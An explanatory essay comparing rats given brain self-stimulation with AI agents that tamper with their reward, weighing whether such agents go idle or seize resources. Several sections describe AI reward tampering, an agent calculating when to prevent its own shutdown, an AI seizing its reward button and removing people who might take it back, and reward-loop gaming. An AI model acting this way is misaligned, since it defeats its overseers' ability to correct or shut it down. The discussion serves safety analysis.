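# Differences between animals and machines that gain control of their own reward

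## What is reward hijacking, and what is the disagreement about?

Reward hijacking means delivering a reward signal directly, without the behaviour or outcome that it normally follows. Food, water and sex usually trigger the brain activity that makes a rat repeat what it has just done. An electric current in the right part of the brain appears to excite some of the same cells without any of them. When an animal, person or machine triggers its own reward signal this way, it is commonly called wireheading.

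Neuroscientists have studied animals that control their own reward since the 1950s. AI safety researchers took up the subject later because many artificial agents also act on a reward signal, and a capable one might find a way to supply that signal itself. Some writers expect such a machine to ignore the rest of the world, while others expect it to defend its supply of reward against anyone who might cut it off. Both sides have cited animals and addicts as evidence, but how well this evidence supports either view depends on why the animals behave as they do.

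### The 1954 experiment

In late 1953 James Olds, a psychologist with little experience of brain surgery, was learning to implant electrodes at McGill University in Montreal. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) recounts that he aimed for a rat's midbrain, but the electrode ended up well forward of it. Olds passed a brief current whenever the rat went to one corner of its enclosure, and the rat kept going back there. In his own description, reprinted in *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), he then drew the rat to a different corner within five minutes by rewarding each step in the right direction, and after that to almost any spot he chose. Olds had hijacked the rat's reward, but the rat was not yet wireheading because a person controlled the current.

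Olds and Peter Milner, the graduate student who had taught him the surgery, then let the rats control the current themselves. Milner built a Skinner box, a chamber in which an animal can press a lever for a reward, and each press sent current to the rat's own electrode. Psychologists call this self-stimulation. Olds and Milner published the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). On each test day, a rat had three hours with the current available and then thirty minutes with the lever disconnected. Its score was the percentage of half-minute intervals in which it pressed the lever at least once (NeuWrite West, *Olds & Milner, 1954*).

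The experiment used 15 rats, with electrodes in different parts of the brain. According to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes, the four with electrodes in the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain, pressed the lever in 75 to 92 per cent of intervals with the current on and in 6 to 21 per cent with it off. Two rats with electrodes in a region that relays hearing signals never pressed the lever while the current was on, but did so in 21 to 31 per cent of intervals once it was off, which suggests that they disliked the current.

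People retelling the experiment often say these rats pressed the lever 1,920 times an hour, or sixteen times every half-minute. The score can't confirm that rate, because a rat that pressed only once in each half-minute would also reach 100 per cent. Olds described the first rat in the lever box as pressing about once every five seconds, or some 720 times an hour. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) later reported up to 7,000 presses an hour with the electrode at one site in the midbrain, but only about 200 with it at the front of the forebrain, so an hourly rate means little without the electrode's position.

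After thirty minutes the experimenter cut the first rat's current. The rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. One free shock started it pressing again, and when the current stopped again, it pressed a few more times and slept.

### Reward, return and the planning horizon

In psychology a reward is whatever makes an animal more likely to repeat what it did just before. Computer scientists use the word more narrowly, for a number that a program receives, without implying anything about pleasure. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that builds agents to collect as much reward as they can. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward that depends on the state. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that pushes rocks and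 diamonds around a grid. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

An agent that looked only to its next reward would be very short-sighted, so designers usually have it maximise the return, which is the total of all its rewards from now on. Most versions count later rewards for less. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay:

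return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on.

Suppose a lever gives 1 unit of reward at every step, forever. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while an agent with γ = 0.99 has a return of 100. If a power failure stops the reward after 50 steps, the first agent loses about 0.05 of its 10 units, and the second loses about 60 of its 100.

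An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead consequences still affect its choices. For a discounting agent, this is roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, which gives 10 steps for the first agent and 100 for the second. The power failure is therefore far beyond the first agent's horizon but well within the second's. Everitt and colleagues' agents instead add up undiscounted rewards over an episode of fixed length, so their horizon is the rest of the episode.

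A discount factor determines only how much an agent values future reward. To foresee the power failure and find a way to prevent it, the agent needs a model of the world good enough to represent power supplies. An agent with γ = 0.99 that has learned only that pressing produces reward will keep pressing until the power fails.

### How "wireheading" came to cover machines

A machine's reward usually comes from a program that turns information about the world into a number. The reward channel is everything, physical or computational, that measures the reward and delivers it to the agent. This channel is part of the world the agent acts on, so the agent may be able to alter it. If it had the means, the agent on the grid could leave the diamonds alone and rewrite the program to return a huge number regardless of what was in the goal area.

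Everitt and colleagues note that other writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, call this wireheading. They list the rats of 1954 as a real example, alongside a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game. In this comparison, the electrode corresponds to the rewritten program. An agent could also leave the program intact and falsify the information that reaches it, which Hibbard calls self-delusion in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Rewriting the program and falsifying its information both count as reward hijacking. An agent that earns points by a trick its designers didn't foresee is exploiting a badly chosen reward, which doesn't count because the agent hasn't altered the reward channel.

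The literature on machines leaves out some details of the rat experiments. Everitt and colleagues write that the rats forgot to eat and sleep, and they cite the 1954 experiment, whose three-hour sessions were too short to show either. The evidence that rats neglected food comes from a separate test that Olds described in 1956. He kept a rat without food for 24 hours, then put it in a T-shaped runway with mash at the end of both arms and brain stimulation halfway along the right one. The rat always stopped at the halfway point and never went on to the mash. The evidence about sleep comes from later sessions that lasted a day or more.

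Animals and machines can also differ in how they discover a way to control their reward. A rat could find the pedal by accident. In Olds's later apparatus, rats stepped on it about 25 times in their first hour even when it delivered nothing, because it lay in front of the only opening in the box. A machine might also stumble on its reward channel, but safety researchers worry about a machine that finds the channel because it understands how its reward reaches it. An agent with that much understanding may also understand what could interrupt the reward.

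### Three meanings of "passive"

People who call hijacked animals passive can mean quite different behaviours. The simplest is idleness, in which the animal does nothing. Olds's first rat was idle when it slept beside the lever, but it slept because the lever had stopped delivering reward, which is almost the opposite of the blissful idleness people imagine.

While the current flowed, the rats worked hard at the source of reward and neglected everything else. Olds reported that after its first shock, a rat with a well-placed electrode sniffed in all the corners and handled whatever lay in its path. After two or three presses, it stopped wandering and settled into pressing the lever once or twice a second. The rat was passive only in the sense that it ignored the rest of its surroundings.

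Securing the source of reward is a further kind of behavior, in which an agent acts on the wider world to keep the reward coming, for example by storing power, guarding the generator or disabling anyone who might cut the power. A rat can endure pain for stimulation without doing this. Olds let rats stimulate themselves three times at one lever, then made them cross an electrified grid to earn three more at another. They tolerated far more painful shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would accept to eat. But each crossing earned them three stimulations and did nothing to secure the supply.

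None of these rats secured its supply of current, but none could have, because the source was outside the box and nothing a rat did inside would have protected it. Their failure to guard the supply is therefore weak evidence about what they would have done if they had been able to.

### The two views

On the self-limiting view, an agent that controls its own reward is mostly harmless because it stops acting on the wider world. Such an agent used to act on the world because doing so led to reward, so once it can get the reward directly, it has no further reason to seek diamonds or goal areas. It may end up idle or absorbed in its reward, and either way it is useless to its owners.

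The resource-seizing view holds that the agent acquires resources and removes threats to keep receiving reward. Its supporters can use a definition from Everitt and colleagues, which says that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. Keeping the power on fits this definition whenever the agent can affect the power supply. Keeping programmers away from the altered code fits too, and the same paper describes a hypothetical agent that changes its own reward function and then avoids having it corrected.

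Both views assume that the agent keeps pursuing reward. They differ over whether anything in the outside world can still affect how much it gets. The lever in the earlier example gives the maximum reward at every step, but the power failure still reduces the return of the agent with γ = 0.99 by about 60 units. Full reward now does not guarantee full return, so the self-limiting view needs a further reason why the agent would not act to prevent the loss. The agent might give the future little weight, fail to foresee the power failure, have no way to prevent it, or come to want the reward less. Animals are relevant because they may have these limits.

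### From animals to machines

An argument that runs from hijacked animals to machines needs three steps:

1. Hijacked animals are passive, in some stated sense.
2. A particular biological limit causes that passivity.
3. The machine in question has that limit, or lacks it.

The description of the animals can be wrong, or true of only some of them. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a University of Michigan review from the 1960s, reports that rewarding stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, deep in the brain, seemed to go with higher general activity, while rewarding stimulation near the olfactory cortex often seemed to go with lower activity. The premise that hijacked animals do nothing therefore describes, at best, the second group. An argument also has to use "passive" in the same sense throughout. Rats that are absorbed in getting reward may support a prediction that machines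 would be too, but a prediction that machines would be idle needs other evidence.

Finding the cause is harder, because several limits could produce the same behaviour. The rat that slept after seven fruitless presses may have been tired or satiated, meaning it had had enough stimulation for the time being, or some bodily need may have taken over. In animals that have had a great deal of reward, the cause could also be tolerance, the weakening of a dose's effect with repeated exposure. Or the rat may have been unable to conceive of a power supply that somebody could restore. Watching it sleep does not show which explanation is right, and the explanations have different implications for a machine that never tires but plans poorly, or one that plans well and has no body to feed.

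Whether an artificial agent has a limit depends on its design. A designer can set the discount factor γ close to 0 or close to 1, and can write a reward that loses value as the agent collects more of it, so any claim that machines lack a limit has to specify the kind of machine.

Even when all three steps hold, people can conclude too much from them. Suppose that rats leave their supply unguarded only because they tire, and that a certain machine never tires. We then can't use the rat experiments to predict what the machine will do. It might press its lever indefinitely and ignore everything else, as an untiring rat perhaps would, or it might take over a power station. We have one less reason to expect the machine to be passive, but to expect it to seize anything, we would need a separate argument, based on its design, that it would foresee an interruption, gain by preventing it and be able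 to do so.

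## How have both sides argued from rats and addicts?

Few writers who compare machines with hijacked animals work through all three of these steps. Most pick one memorable case and apply one feature of it to machines, without asking what caused that feature in the animal. Writers on the self-limiting side tend to pick a rat in a box or use no animal at all, while those on the resource-seizing side nearly always pick a drug addict.

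### The machine that takes the easy way out

The best-known version of the self-limiting view comes from a tongue-in-cheek tweet. According to the blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach proposed that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". The theorem is named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. Bach was answering a thought experiment of Bostrom's, in which an AI whose goal is to make paperclips turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Rewriting the program that counts the paperclips might take the AI only a moment and would be far easier than converting a planet.

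Bach used no animal evidence. Neither did the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, whose *The Futurological Congress* (1971) contains a similar rule. In the novel, a dim machine does whatever people tell it, but a clever one first works out whether doing the task would be easier than getting out of it. One kind of computer pretends to be stupid so that people will leave it alone.

A fuller version of the argument is based on comparing the machine's options. Suppose an AI's reward is the number of smiles that its cameras detect. It could cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces. It could also feed pictures of smiles into the cameras, raise the count directly or replace the program that does the counting. These shortcuts are all faster and more likely to work than the catastrophic plan, so an agent looking for the best way to get reward would choose one of them. The argument has no premise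 about rats or addicts, so mistakes in the rat story don't weaken it.

The weak point of Bach's rule is the word "harder", because the rule includes no argument that machines share animals' reluctance to work. Effort uses energy and causes fatigue in animals, so they have a reason to prefer the easier of two routes to the same reward. The return that a reinforcement learner maximises has no term for effort unless a designer adds one. Without that term, a difficult plan is worse for the agent only if it delays reward, risks failure or uses up resources it needs.

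The rule also covers only getting reward, not keeping it. Suppose an agent has rewritten its program to receive 1 unit of reward at every step, and its owners will switch it off after 50 steps. It can prevent the shutdown permanently, but only by working without reward for the first 10 steps. If its discount factor is 0.99, doing nothing gives it a return of about 40 and preventing the shutdown gives about 90. If its discount factor is 0.9, doing nothing gives about 9.9 and prevention only about 3.5. Both agents have hacked their reward and face the same task, but only the second behaves as Bach predicted. If the reward keeps flowing while the agent works, even the second agent gains slightly by preventing the shutdown.

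### Civilisations that lose interest in the world

Other writers have applied the idea to whole societies, some of them starting from Olds's rats. *Drugs, robots and the pursuit of pleasure*, by Thomas Moynihan and Anders Sandberg (The Conversation, 2021), traces this tradition. In 1964 Lem compared the rats with modern consumers of cinema, pornography and Disneyland. He conjectured that technological civilisations might seal themselves inside artificial pleasures, which would explain why astronomers have found no sign of them. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent also cited Olds's experiments, and saw the drug use of the 1960s as the start of the same process. At a 1971 conference on the search for extraterrestrials, he suggested that civilisations sink into intoxicated bliss and never expand into space.

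Lem and Stent applied the rats' absorption in reward to civilisations, but left out the conditions that made it possible. An experimenter housed Olds's rats and supplied the electric current, whereas a civilisation has to grow its own food and run its own power stations. Somebody in it must therefore keep working for the pleasure to last.

The idea that pleasure ends in paralysis is also older than the evidence for it. Moynihan and Sandberg found that the novelist Olaf Stapledon wrote in the 1930s about skullcaps that bring down a civilisation by stimulating the brain directly, some twenty years before Olds implanted his first electrode. In Victorian Britain, the biologist Ray Lankester worried that comfort might be turning people into "intellectual barnacles". He had in mind *Sacculina*, a barnacle that starts life with a segmented body and a head, then attaches itself to a host and becomes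 a headless blob. Moynihan and Sandberg warn that we should suspect a preconception when an idea is this old and keeps coming back. People who already expected pleasure to end in paralysis found the rats a convenient illustration and had little reason to ask why the rats behaved as they did.

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, consider the same explanation for the absence of aliens and doubt it. People differ in how strongly drugs attract them, and most of those who could obtain opiates never try them. If some members of a civilisation devoted themselves to pleasure, natural selection would favour those who didn't. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, describes a similar process among machines, in which those that wirehead stagnate and lose out to those that don't. He thinks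 this would work for machines up to about human level, but not for a single superintelligence with no rivals. Such selection is compatible with the view that wireheading is self-limiting in the individual, and it gives us a reason to expect that idle agents, even if common at first, will not shape the future.

A machine can also do great damage by ceasing to act. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine an AI that governs the world, finds a way to set its own reward to the maximum and halts. The robots, vehicles and medical implants under its control would probably halt too, or malfunction. The self-limiting view would be right that this machine stops acting but wrong that it is harmless, because people would have come to depend on its work.

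### Rats and simple learners

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, relies on the rats more heavily than most writers. In his account they stimulate themselves without rest, cross an electrified grid to reach the lever, lose all interest in sex, sleep, food and water, and die early. Olds and Milner's 1954 experiment showed no such deaths. Turchin and Denkenberger repeat the claim in their introduction but correct it later in the same paper. They say that Olds and Milner never measured starvation, and that the experimenters killed the rats to examine their brains.

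After discussing the rats, Yampolskiy lists ways in which a machine with access to its own reward might go wrong. It might find a simple action that brings immediate reward and repeat it endlessly, kill everyone who might reduce its reward, or convert the matter of the universe into computer memory so that it can store an ever larger number. A rat pressing a lever resembles only the first of these machines. Yampolskiy uses the rats to introduce both idle and murderous machines, so the rat example can't show which kind to expect.

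His one historical example of a machine that stopped is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find that it had shut itself off. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted for as much as making a new discovery, and a program that does nothing makes no errors. A rat in the lever box has no such reason to be idle, because it receives no current unless it presses the lever. A machine that stops after changing its own standards may have done so because the new standards reward inaction.

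Moynihan and Sandberg take their example from a racing game. In 2016 two researchers trained an AI to play CoastRunners, in which a player is supposed to finish a course but also collects items along it. The AI earned its reward from the items. It found a place where it could skid in a circle and collect them forever, and it never finished the course. Moynihan and Sandberg compare it with both the rats and human addicts. The parallel is weaker than it looks, because the AI exploited a badly chosen reward but didn't interfere with its reward channel. The example does show that a learner can repeat a rewarding loop indefinitely without affecting anything outside it.

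Tomasik (2014) explains why such learners get stuck. He imagines a light-seeking robot that ends up pressed against a lightbulb for ever. A simple reinforcement learner, he says, learns which situations and actions tend to bring reward, but not how the world works. It might discover the equivalent of a drug by accident, as an animal might, and would then "generally just get stuck and accomplish little of importance". Unlike most writers on either side, Tomasik identifies the limit that makes the robot harmless, its ignorance of how the world works, and applies his conclusion only to machines that share it. He expects AIs with detailed beliefs about the world to behave quite differently. Such an AI might seize control of the Earth's resources, then spread into space to gather more computing power and protect itself.

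He also suggests that reinforcement learners will tend to wirehead unless they get bored or find that more of the same reward is worth less to them. Without such a mechanism, an agent may keep exploiting a single source of reward until it dies of exhaustion or dehydration. He thinks animals evolved to value more of the same reward less because extra resources add less and less to their chances of leaving descendants.

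On this reasoning, a machine that could never get enough reward would become more absorbed in it without becoming more ambitious. Tomasik's insatiable agent dies beside the source of its reward because it can't foresee that dying will end it.

Moynihan and Sandberg mention a boisterous monkey, described by the scientist John Lilly in 1961, that became preoccupied with pulling a lever for stimulation and grew overweight from inactivity. It doesn't fit the picture of a caged rat that works itself to death, since it must have kept eating. This is a single anecdote from a researcher they call extremely eccentric, but it is closer to blissful idleness than anything Olds saw in his rats.

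### Addicts who need the next dose

In *The Wirehead Problem*, Tyler describes a rat in a Skinner box that stimulates itself and loses interest in food, water and sex. But he bases his warning about danger on human addicts. He argues that a wirehead may have to work to stay in ecstasy, so it won't necessarily sit and do nothing. Heroin addicts, for example, have found a short cut to pleasure but still need money for the drug, which can lead to crime and violence.

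Tyler carries over the need for a continuing supply from addicts to machines. He writes only that the pleasure "may" require effort, and he doesn't discuss when a machine's would. An addict needs money because other people own the heroin. A machine that has rewritten its reward program doesn't need to buy its reward, though it still needs electricity and working hardware. Whether it has anything like the addict's problem depends on who provides these and how secure the supply is.

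Turchin and Denkenberger also use addicts as a warning. They liken an addict to Bostrom's paperclip-making AI, because both pursue something useless at other people's expense. But they attribute addicts' crimes to cravings during withdrawal, which can drive people to serious crimes for small sums of money. An addict might steal because he foresees that his supply will run out, or because it has run out and he already feels ill. A machine with a good model of the world could also foresee losing its reward, but it would go through withdrawal only if somebody had built it to suffer when the reward stopped. If withdrawal causes most of the crime, then what addicts do to get drugs is as doubtful a guide to how machines would behave as the rat's passivity.

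Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* is the most influential on this side, and it depends less on addicts than readers might suppose. It starts from a difference between animals and digital minds. As the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12* summarise it, an animal has to act in the outside world to reach the internal states it seeks, while an AI with enough access to its own workings can reach them more easily by changing itself. Bostrom agrees with the self-limiting view up to this point.

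He then considers the suggestion that such an AI would max out its reward and lose interest in everything else, like a heroin addict. He replies that even an addict acts to secure the next dose. An AI that maximises its expected future reward would likewise use its resources to increase the reward, make it last longer or reduce the risk of an interruption. It could always build another backup system. If it ran out of ideas for reducing the risk, it could build more computers to look for new ideas. Collecting the reward might take very little of its time or intelligence, leaving the rest for this work.

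The addict in this passage is only an illustration. The argument's premises are that the AI maximises expected future reward, that more resources can always reduce the remaining risk a little, and that the AI is too powerful for anyone to stop. To reject the conclusion, one has to deny one of these premises, and facts about heroin don't bear on any of them. Bostrom extends the same reasoning to an AI whose goal is to make only a fixed number of paperclips, such as a million. In a note, he concedes that some reinforcement learning systems might be safely incapacitated once they discovered wireheading, but he doesn't say which, and he adds that a design meant to work this way could easily fail for unexpected reasons.

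Moynihan and Sandberg come closest to asking whether the cause of passivity carries over to machines. They describe a future AI that can edit its own source code and administer its own rewards, which they call a "super-junkie". They observe that a human addict's bliss often comes with stupor or inebriation, but a machine's may not. They then cite Bostrom's conjecture that such a machine might devote all its abilities to "reducing the risk of future disruption". The argument has the right form, since it proposes a cause for the addict's passivity and suggests that machines lack it, but it doesn't establish that stupor is the cause. The rats that Olds watched also left their supply unprotected, even though they were busy and not stupefied.

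Other safety researchers have treated addiction almost as an engineering method. They imagine an AI designed to learn somewhat as a brain does, with its reward wired to a physical button on a wall. After a few presses it would want more, much as a person or an animal wants more of an addictive drug after a few doses. Its owners could then offer to press the button in exchange for work, such as writing an app, as Olds used the current to lead his first rat around its enclosure. But once the AI was able to take the button for itself, it would have a motive to do so, and to get rid of anybody who might take it back.

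This scenario describes the machine in more detail than Tyler or Bostrom do. The AI learns continuously, models the world and makes plans. A few rewards are enough to make it plan for more, just as one good meal is enough to send a person back across town to the same restaurant. Many human addicts wish they could stop wanting the drug, because they also want other things, such as health or their families' respect. The machine would have no such wish, because its designers would have removed all its other drives, leaving nothing to compete with the button. This difference makes the machine much less like an addict. It would form a strong desire after a few doses, as an addict does, but the expectation that it would seize the button rests on its ability to plan.

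Some researchers reject even the first step, that an AI trained with rewards will want the rewards themselves. They argue that if people have always pressed a reward button when an AI put rubbish in a bin, the AI may come to care about rubbish and bins and have no interest in the button. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would change what the AI cares about. A person who has never taken heroin can know what it does and decline it for the same reason.

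### Would a machine hijack its reward at all?

Several writers use the comparison with drugs to argue about whether a machine would hijack its reward in the first place. If it would refuse, the two sides' disagreement about hijacked machines would not arise.

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost all advanced systems would protect both their utility function, the rule by which they rank outcomes, and the equipment that measures their performance. Yampolskiy quotes his example of a chess machine that values the total number of games it will win. The machine keeps this total in a counter in its memory, and it could wirehead by raising the counter without playing. Before changing itself, it predicts that the changed version would spend its time raising the counter and win fewer games, so it rejects the change and works hard to prevent it. Omohundro treats wireheading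 as a known weakness of living things that a well-designed machine would guard against.

Defenders of Bach's rule reply that if designers can make a machine understand winning well enough to reject a rigged counter, they should be able to make it understand an instruction not to endanger anyone equally well. If they can't make it understand safety, they probably can't make it understand chess either, and it will take the short cut. The usual answer is that safety leaves less room for error, because designers would need every important safeguard to hold, and a single failure in a powerful machine could be a catastrophe.

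In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard reports that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because his motives are defined in terms of his model of the world. He argues that agents built on the same principle can avoid wireheading. He contrasts them with reinforcement learners, which value the reward signal itself, and which Ring and Orseau had shown would choose to wirehead. But introspection is weak evidence for his explanation, since a person might also stay away from methamphetamine because it is illegal or because it ruins people's health.

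Yampolskiy is less confident that intelligence protects anyone, because some people do take drugs. He argues that people have no explicit reward function and pick up their goals more or less arbitrarily, so somebody without a strong purpose has no reason not to wirehead. He cites research finding that more intelligent people are more likely to experiment with drugs, and observes that people devoted to a cause, such as Gandhi, seem less prone to it. These are loose generalisations, and trying a drug is very different from giving up every other goal for it.

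His other argument doesn't depend on addicts. To refuse every harmful change to itself, a machine would have to predict the effects of each change correctly. Even if it were right 99 per cent of the time, a machine that makes trillions of decisions a second would go wrong as soon as somebody turned it on. This overstates the problem, because very few of those decisions would be about altering its own reward, and a cautious machine could make such alterations rarely. But it does show that a machine could end up wireheaded without choosing to be.

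A machine that avoids wireheading is not necessarily safe. Omohundro expects systems that guard their utility functions to also protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. On his account, a chess machine might try to get more computers for chess, just as Bostrom's wirehead might try to get them for its reward.

### The cage and the street

The rat and the addict differ in their circumstances at least as much as in their species. The table compares them with two other cases.

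| | What the next reward takes | What could cut it off | What the recipient can do about that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat in a lever box | One press | An experimenter outside the box | Nothing |
| Patient with a brain stimulator | A turn of a dial | Relatives who take the stimulator away | Demand it back |
| Heroin addict | Money and a seller | Poverty or arrest | Earn, borrow or steal |
| Machine with a rewritten reward | Perhaps nothing | A power failure, or owners who repair the machine | Depends on its abilities and access |

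The rats and addicts that writers use as examples live in different circumstances. The rat gets its reward freely and cannot reach the supply, while the addict has to leave the house to get any reward at all. Those circumstances would lead us to expect a passive rat and an active addict. A fair test of the difference between rats and people would hold the circumstances constant, either by giving a rat a supply that it could lose and defend, or by giving a person an unlimited supply that took no effort to get.

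Moynihan and Sandberg mention a researcher from Olds's laboratory who asked whether an "animal more intelligent than the rat" would behave in the same maladaptive way. Experimenters had already tested monkeys and dolphins. But those animals, like the rats, lived in enclosures and depended on people to provide the current, so if a monkey were passive, we couldn't tell whether limited intelligence or captivity was the reason.

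In 1986, the neurologist Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a patient who comes closer to a fair test. Turchin and Denkenberger quote the case at length. Surgeons had implanted an electrode deep in her brain to relieve chronic pain, and she found that it also produced erotic sensations. She came to use the stimulator all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a chronic ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. She often tampered with the device to make the current stronger. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back. Over the last two years of this use, she became almost completely inactive.

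The patient with the electrode was as free as a heroin addict and could get stimulation as easily as a rat. Like the rats, she did hardly anything else while she had the stimulator, but when her family had it, she tried to influence other people to get it back, as an addict might. Both sides could therefore cite her case, but neither should rely on it heavily, because she was a single patient with pain and anxiety attacks, and Turchin and Denkenberger note that the electrode stimulated only part of her reward system. Still, her case suggests that a wirehead may stay inactive only while its supply seems safe.

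In most descriptions of idle wireheads, a caretaker does the work of protecting and maintaining their reward. Moynihan and Sandberg mention a 1975 philosophy paper that imagined warehouses full of people lying in cots and wearing pleasure helmets, and a 1963 novel in which machines reduce human beings to disembodied pleasure centres and look after them. Yampolskiy quotes a description of a civilisation of wireheads whom robots feed and maintain.

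A reinforcement learner that controls its own reward still has something to lose, because its return grows with every further step of reward. A common picture of wireheading leaves this out. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, asks readers to imagine a counter in the agent's head that records how satisfied it is, and something that reaches in and turns the counter up. A counter stays where it is set, so the agent appears to have nothing left to do.

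A machine that took control of its reward today would also start with a caretaker, because its owners would pay for its electricity and repair its hardware. That would make it better off than the addict and much like the rat. But Olds kept the current on because he wanted to see the rat press the lever. A company would have good reason to repair or switch off a machine that had stopped doing useful work, so the machine's idleness would put its supply of reward at risk.

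## Do hijacked animals stop because they have had enough?

Satiation, a temporary fall in a reward's value as an animal consumes more of it, doesn't explain well why Olds's first rat slept once the current was off. A free shock started the rat pressing again, and a rat that had had enough should have ignored it. To find out whether animals ever get enough of a hijacked reward, experimenters have to keep it available and see whether the animals stop.

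### How a meal ends

A hungry rat values its first mouthful of food far more than its fiftieth, because eating sends the brain several signals that can each lower the value of the next mouthful. The mouth registers taste and swallowing at once, and the stomach stretches as it fills. Nutrients then pass into the gut and the blood, where they raise blood sugar and change the release of hormones. Thirst works similarly. Animals usually stop drinking before much of the water has reached the blood, so signals from the mouth, throat and gut must help reduce thirst before then.

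No single route, such as taste or the stomach, provides everything an animal gets from eating. The review *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes dogs that received their daily calories through a vein but kept eating. In some experiments, rats that could press a lever to send food straight into their stomachs never pressed it. In more successful ones, they earned only about 30 per cent of the calories they would normally eat. Hungry rats walked slowly to a place where milk would enter their stomachs, but ran to a place where they could drink it. Taste therefore seems to provide much of the reward, but not all of it. According to *Parallels and Overlap*, a review of how bodily signals affect the brain's reward cells, mice that can't taste sweetness still learn to press a lever for sugar, though more slowly.

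How much mice value sugar relative to direct stimulation of the brain depends on the state of their bodies. In *Nesfatin-1 decreases the motivational and rewarding value of food*, mice chose between sugar water and a calorie-free sweetener that came with laser stimulation of their dopamine neurons, cells that play a large part in reward. Well-fed mice strongly preferred the sweetener with the laser. Fasting shifted their choices towards sugar, and nesfatin-1, a peptide that reduces appetite, eliminated that shift.

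### Reward without a meal

Electrical stimulation doesn't fill a rat's stomach or raise its blood sugar, so the effects that make food less rewarding as a rat eats don't build up, however often it presses the lever. The current may still be less rewarding if the rat has recently eaten, because signals from that meal may reach the cells the electrode excites, depending on where the electrode is.

Olds tested rats hungry one day and full the next, raising the current every eight minutes. At 10 microamperes, one rat pressed three times as often when hungry, but hunger made no difference at any other current. He found no effect of hunger in the part of the anterior hypothalamus he explored. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that at sites where stimulation made rats eat, depriving them of food often greatly increased their pressing.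 So at some sites, the body's signals can still strengthen or weaken a hijacked reward.

Panksepp (1967), in *A study of relations between intracranial self-stimulation and operant behavior*, tried to give brain stimulation the consequences of a meal. He aimed electrodes at the lateral hypothalamus of four rats and ran a tube into each rat's stomach. Every press delivered current, and every fifth press also pumped in about 0.065 millilitres of water, milk or sugar solution.

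Two of the rats began to pause. One that had been eating freely first stopped after 9 millilitres of milk, and one that Panksepp had kept short of food first stopped after 22. They went to the far end of the box and crouched. Free stimulation brought them back to the lever at their old rate, but they stopped again after shorter and shorter intervals.

The other two rats kept pressing. One took in 59 millilitres of sugar solution, which increased its weight by 21 per cent. It was still pressing when Panksepp ended the session to try to save it, and it died overnight. Four rats are too few to show how common either response is, and Panksepp couldn't confirm where the electrodes lay. But the two that paused suggest that self-stimulation can seem insatiable partly because it lacks the after-effects of eating, although even an extreme version of those after-effects didn't stop the rat that died.

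He also ran the reverse comparison, using food that arrived almost as directly as current. Eight rats pressed a lever to get chocolate milk squirted into their mouths through a tube, and then the milk stopped. Over the next 15 minutes, they pressed an average of 149 times when they were hungry, but only 56 times when they had been eating freely. Two free squirts brought five of seven freely fed rats back to the lever within a minute.

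Olds's first rat did much the same when its current stopped. The freely fed rats quickly gave up pressing even though they had received only about two millilitres of milk that day. They had little need for it, so giving up quickly is poor evidence that an animal has had too much of a reward.

### Leaving the current on

In tests Olds reported in 1958, rats given an hour of stimulation a day usually pressed at a steady rate throughout the hour, for as many days or months as he tested them. One rat with an electrode in the posterior hypothalamus made about 5,000 presses an hour on each of 15 days. Another, with its electrode below the septal region, made about 750 an hour. Neither tired of the current from one day to the next, but an hour may be too short for satiation to appear.

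Olds therefore let some rats stimulate themselves for 24 or 48 hours without a break. Those with electrodes in the hypothalamus continued, in his words, "as long as physiological endurance permitted". One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Its steady rate over more than 50,000 presses before it slept is evidence against satiation, because an animal that was gradually getting enough should have slowed down. Its recovery after sleep is weaker evidence, because satiation also wears off with time.

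A rat with an electrode in the septal area, part of the forebrain, pressed about 1,000 times when it had an hour a day, and about 1,000 times in total when it had 24 hours. Olds concluded that rats with forebrain electrodes showed some genuine satiation, while those with hypothalamic electrodes showed none.

Tired muscles can't easily explain the difference, since the hypothalamic rat pressed about fifty times as often before it stopped. Seizures might explain part of it, because repeated forebrain stimulation can trigger them. The contrast may also be less sharp than Olds's results suggest. In later 48-hour sessions, rats with forebrain electrodes paused sooner than those with hypothalamic electrodes but otherwise performed about as well. Olds plotted the records of several animals but didn't say how many he had tested or whether they had food and water during the long sessions.

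The popular picture of an insatiable rat fits the animals with hypothalamic electrodes much better than the four most-cited rats of 1954. Those four had septal electrodes, and Olds later found that rats with electrodes there satiate. The 1954 sessions lasted three hours, which may have been too short for anyone to notice this.

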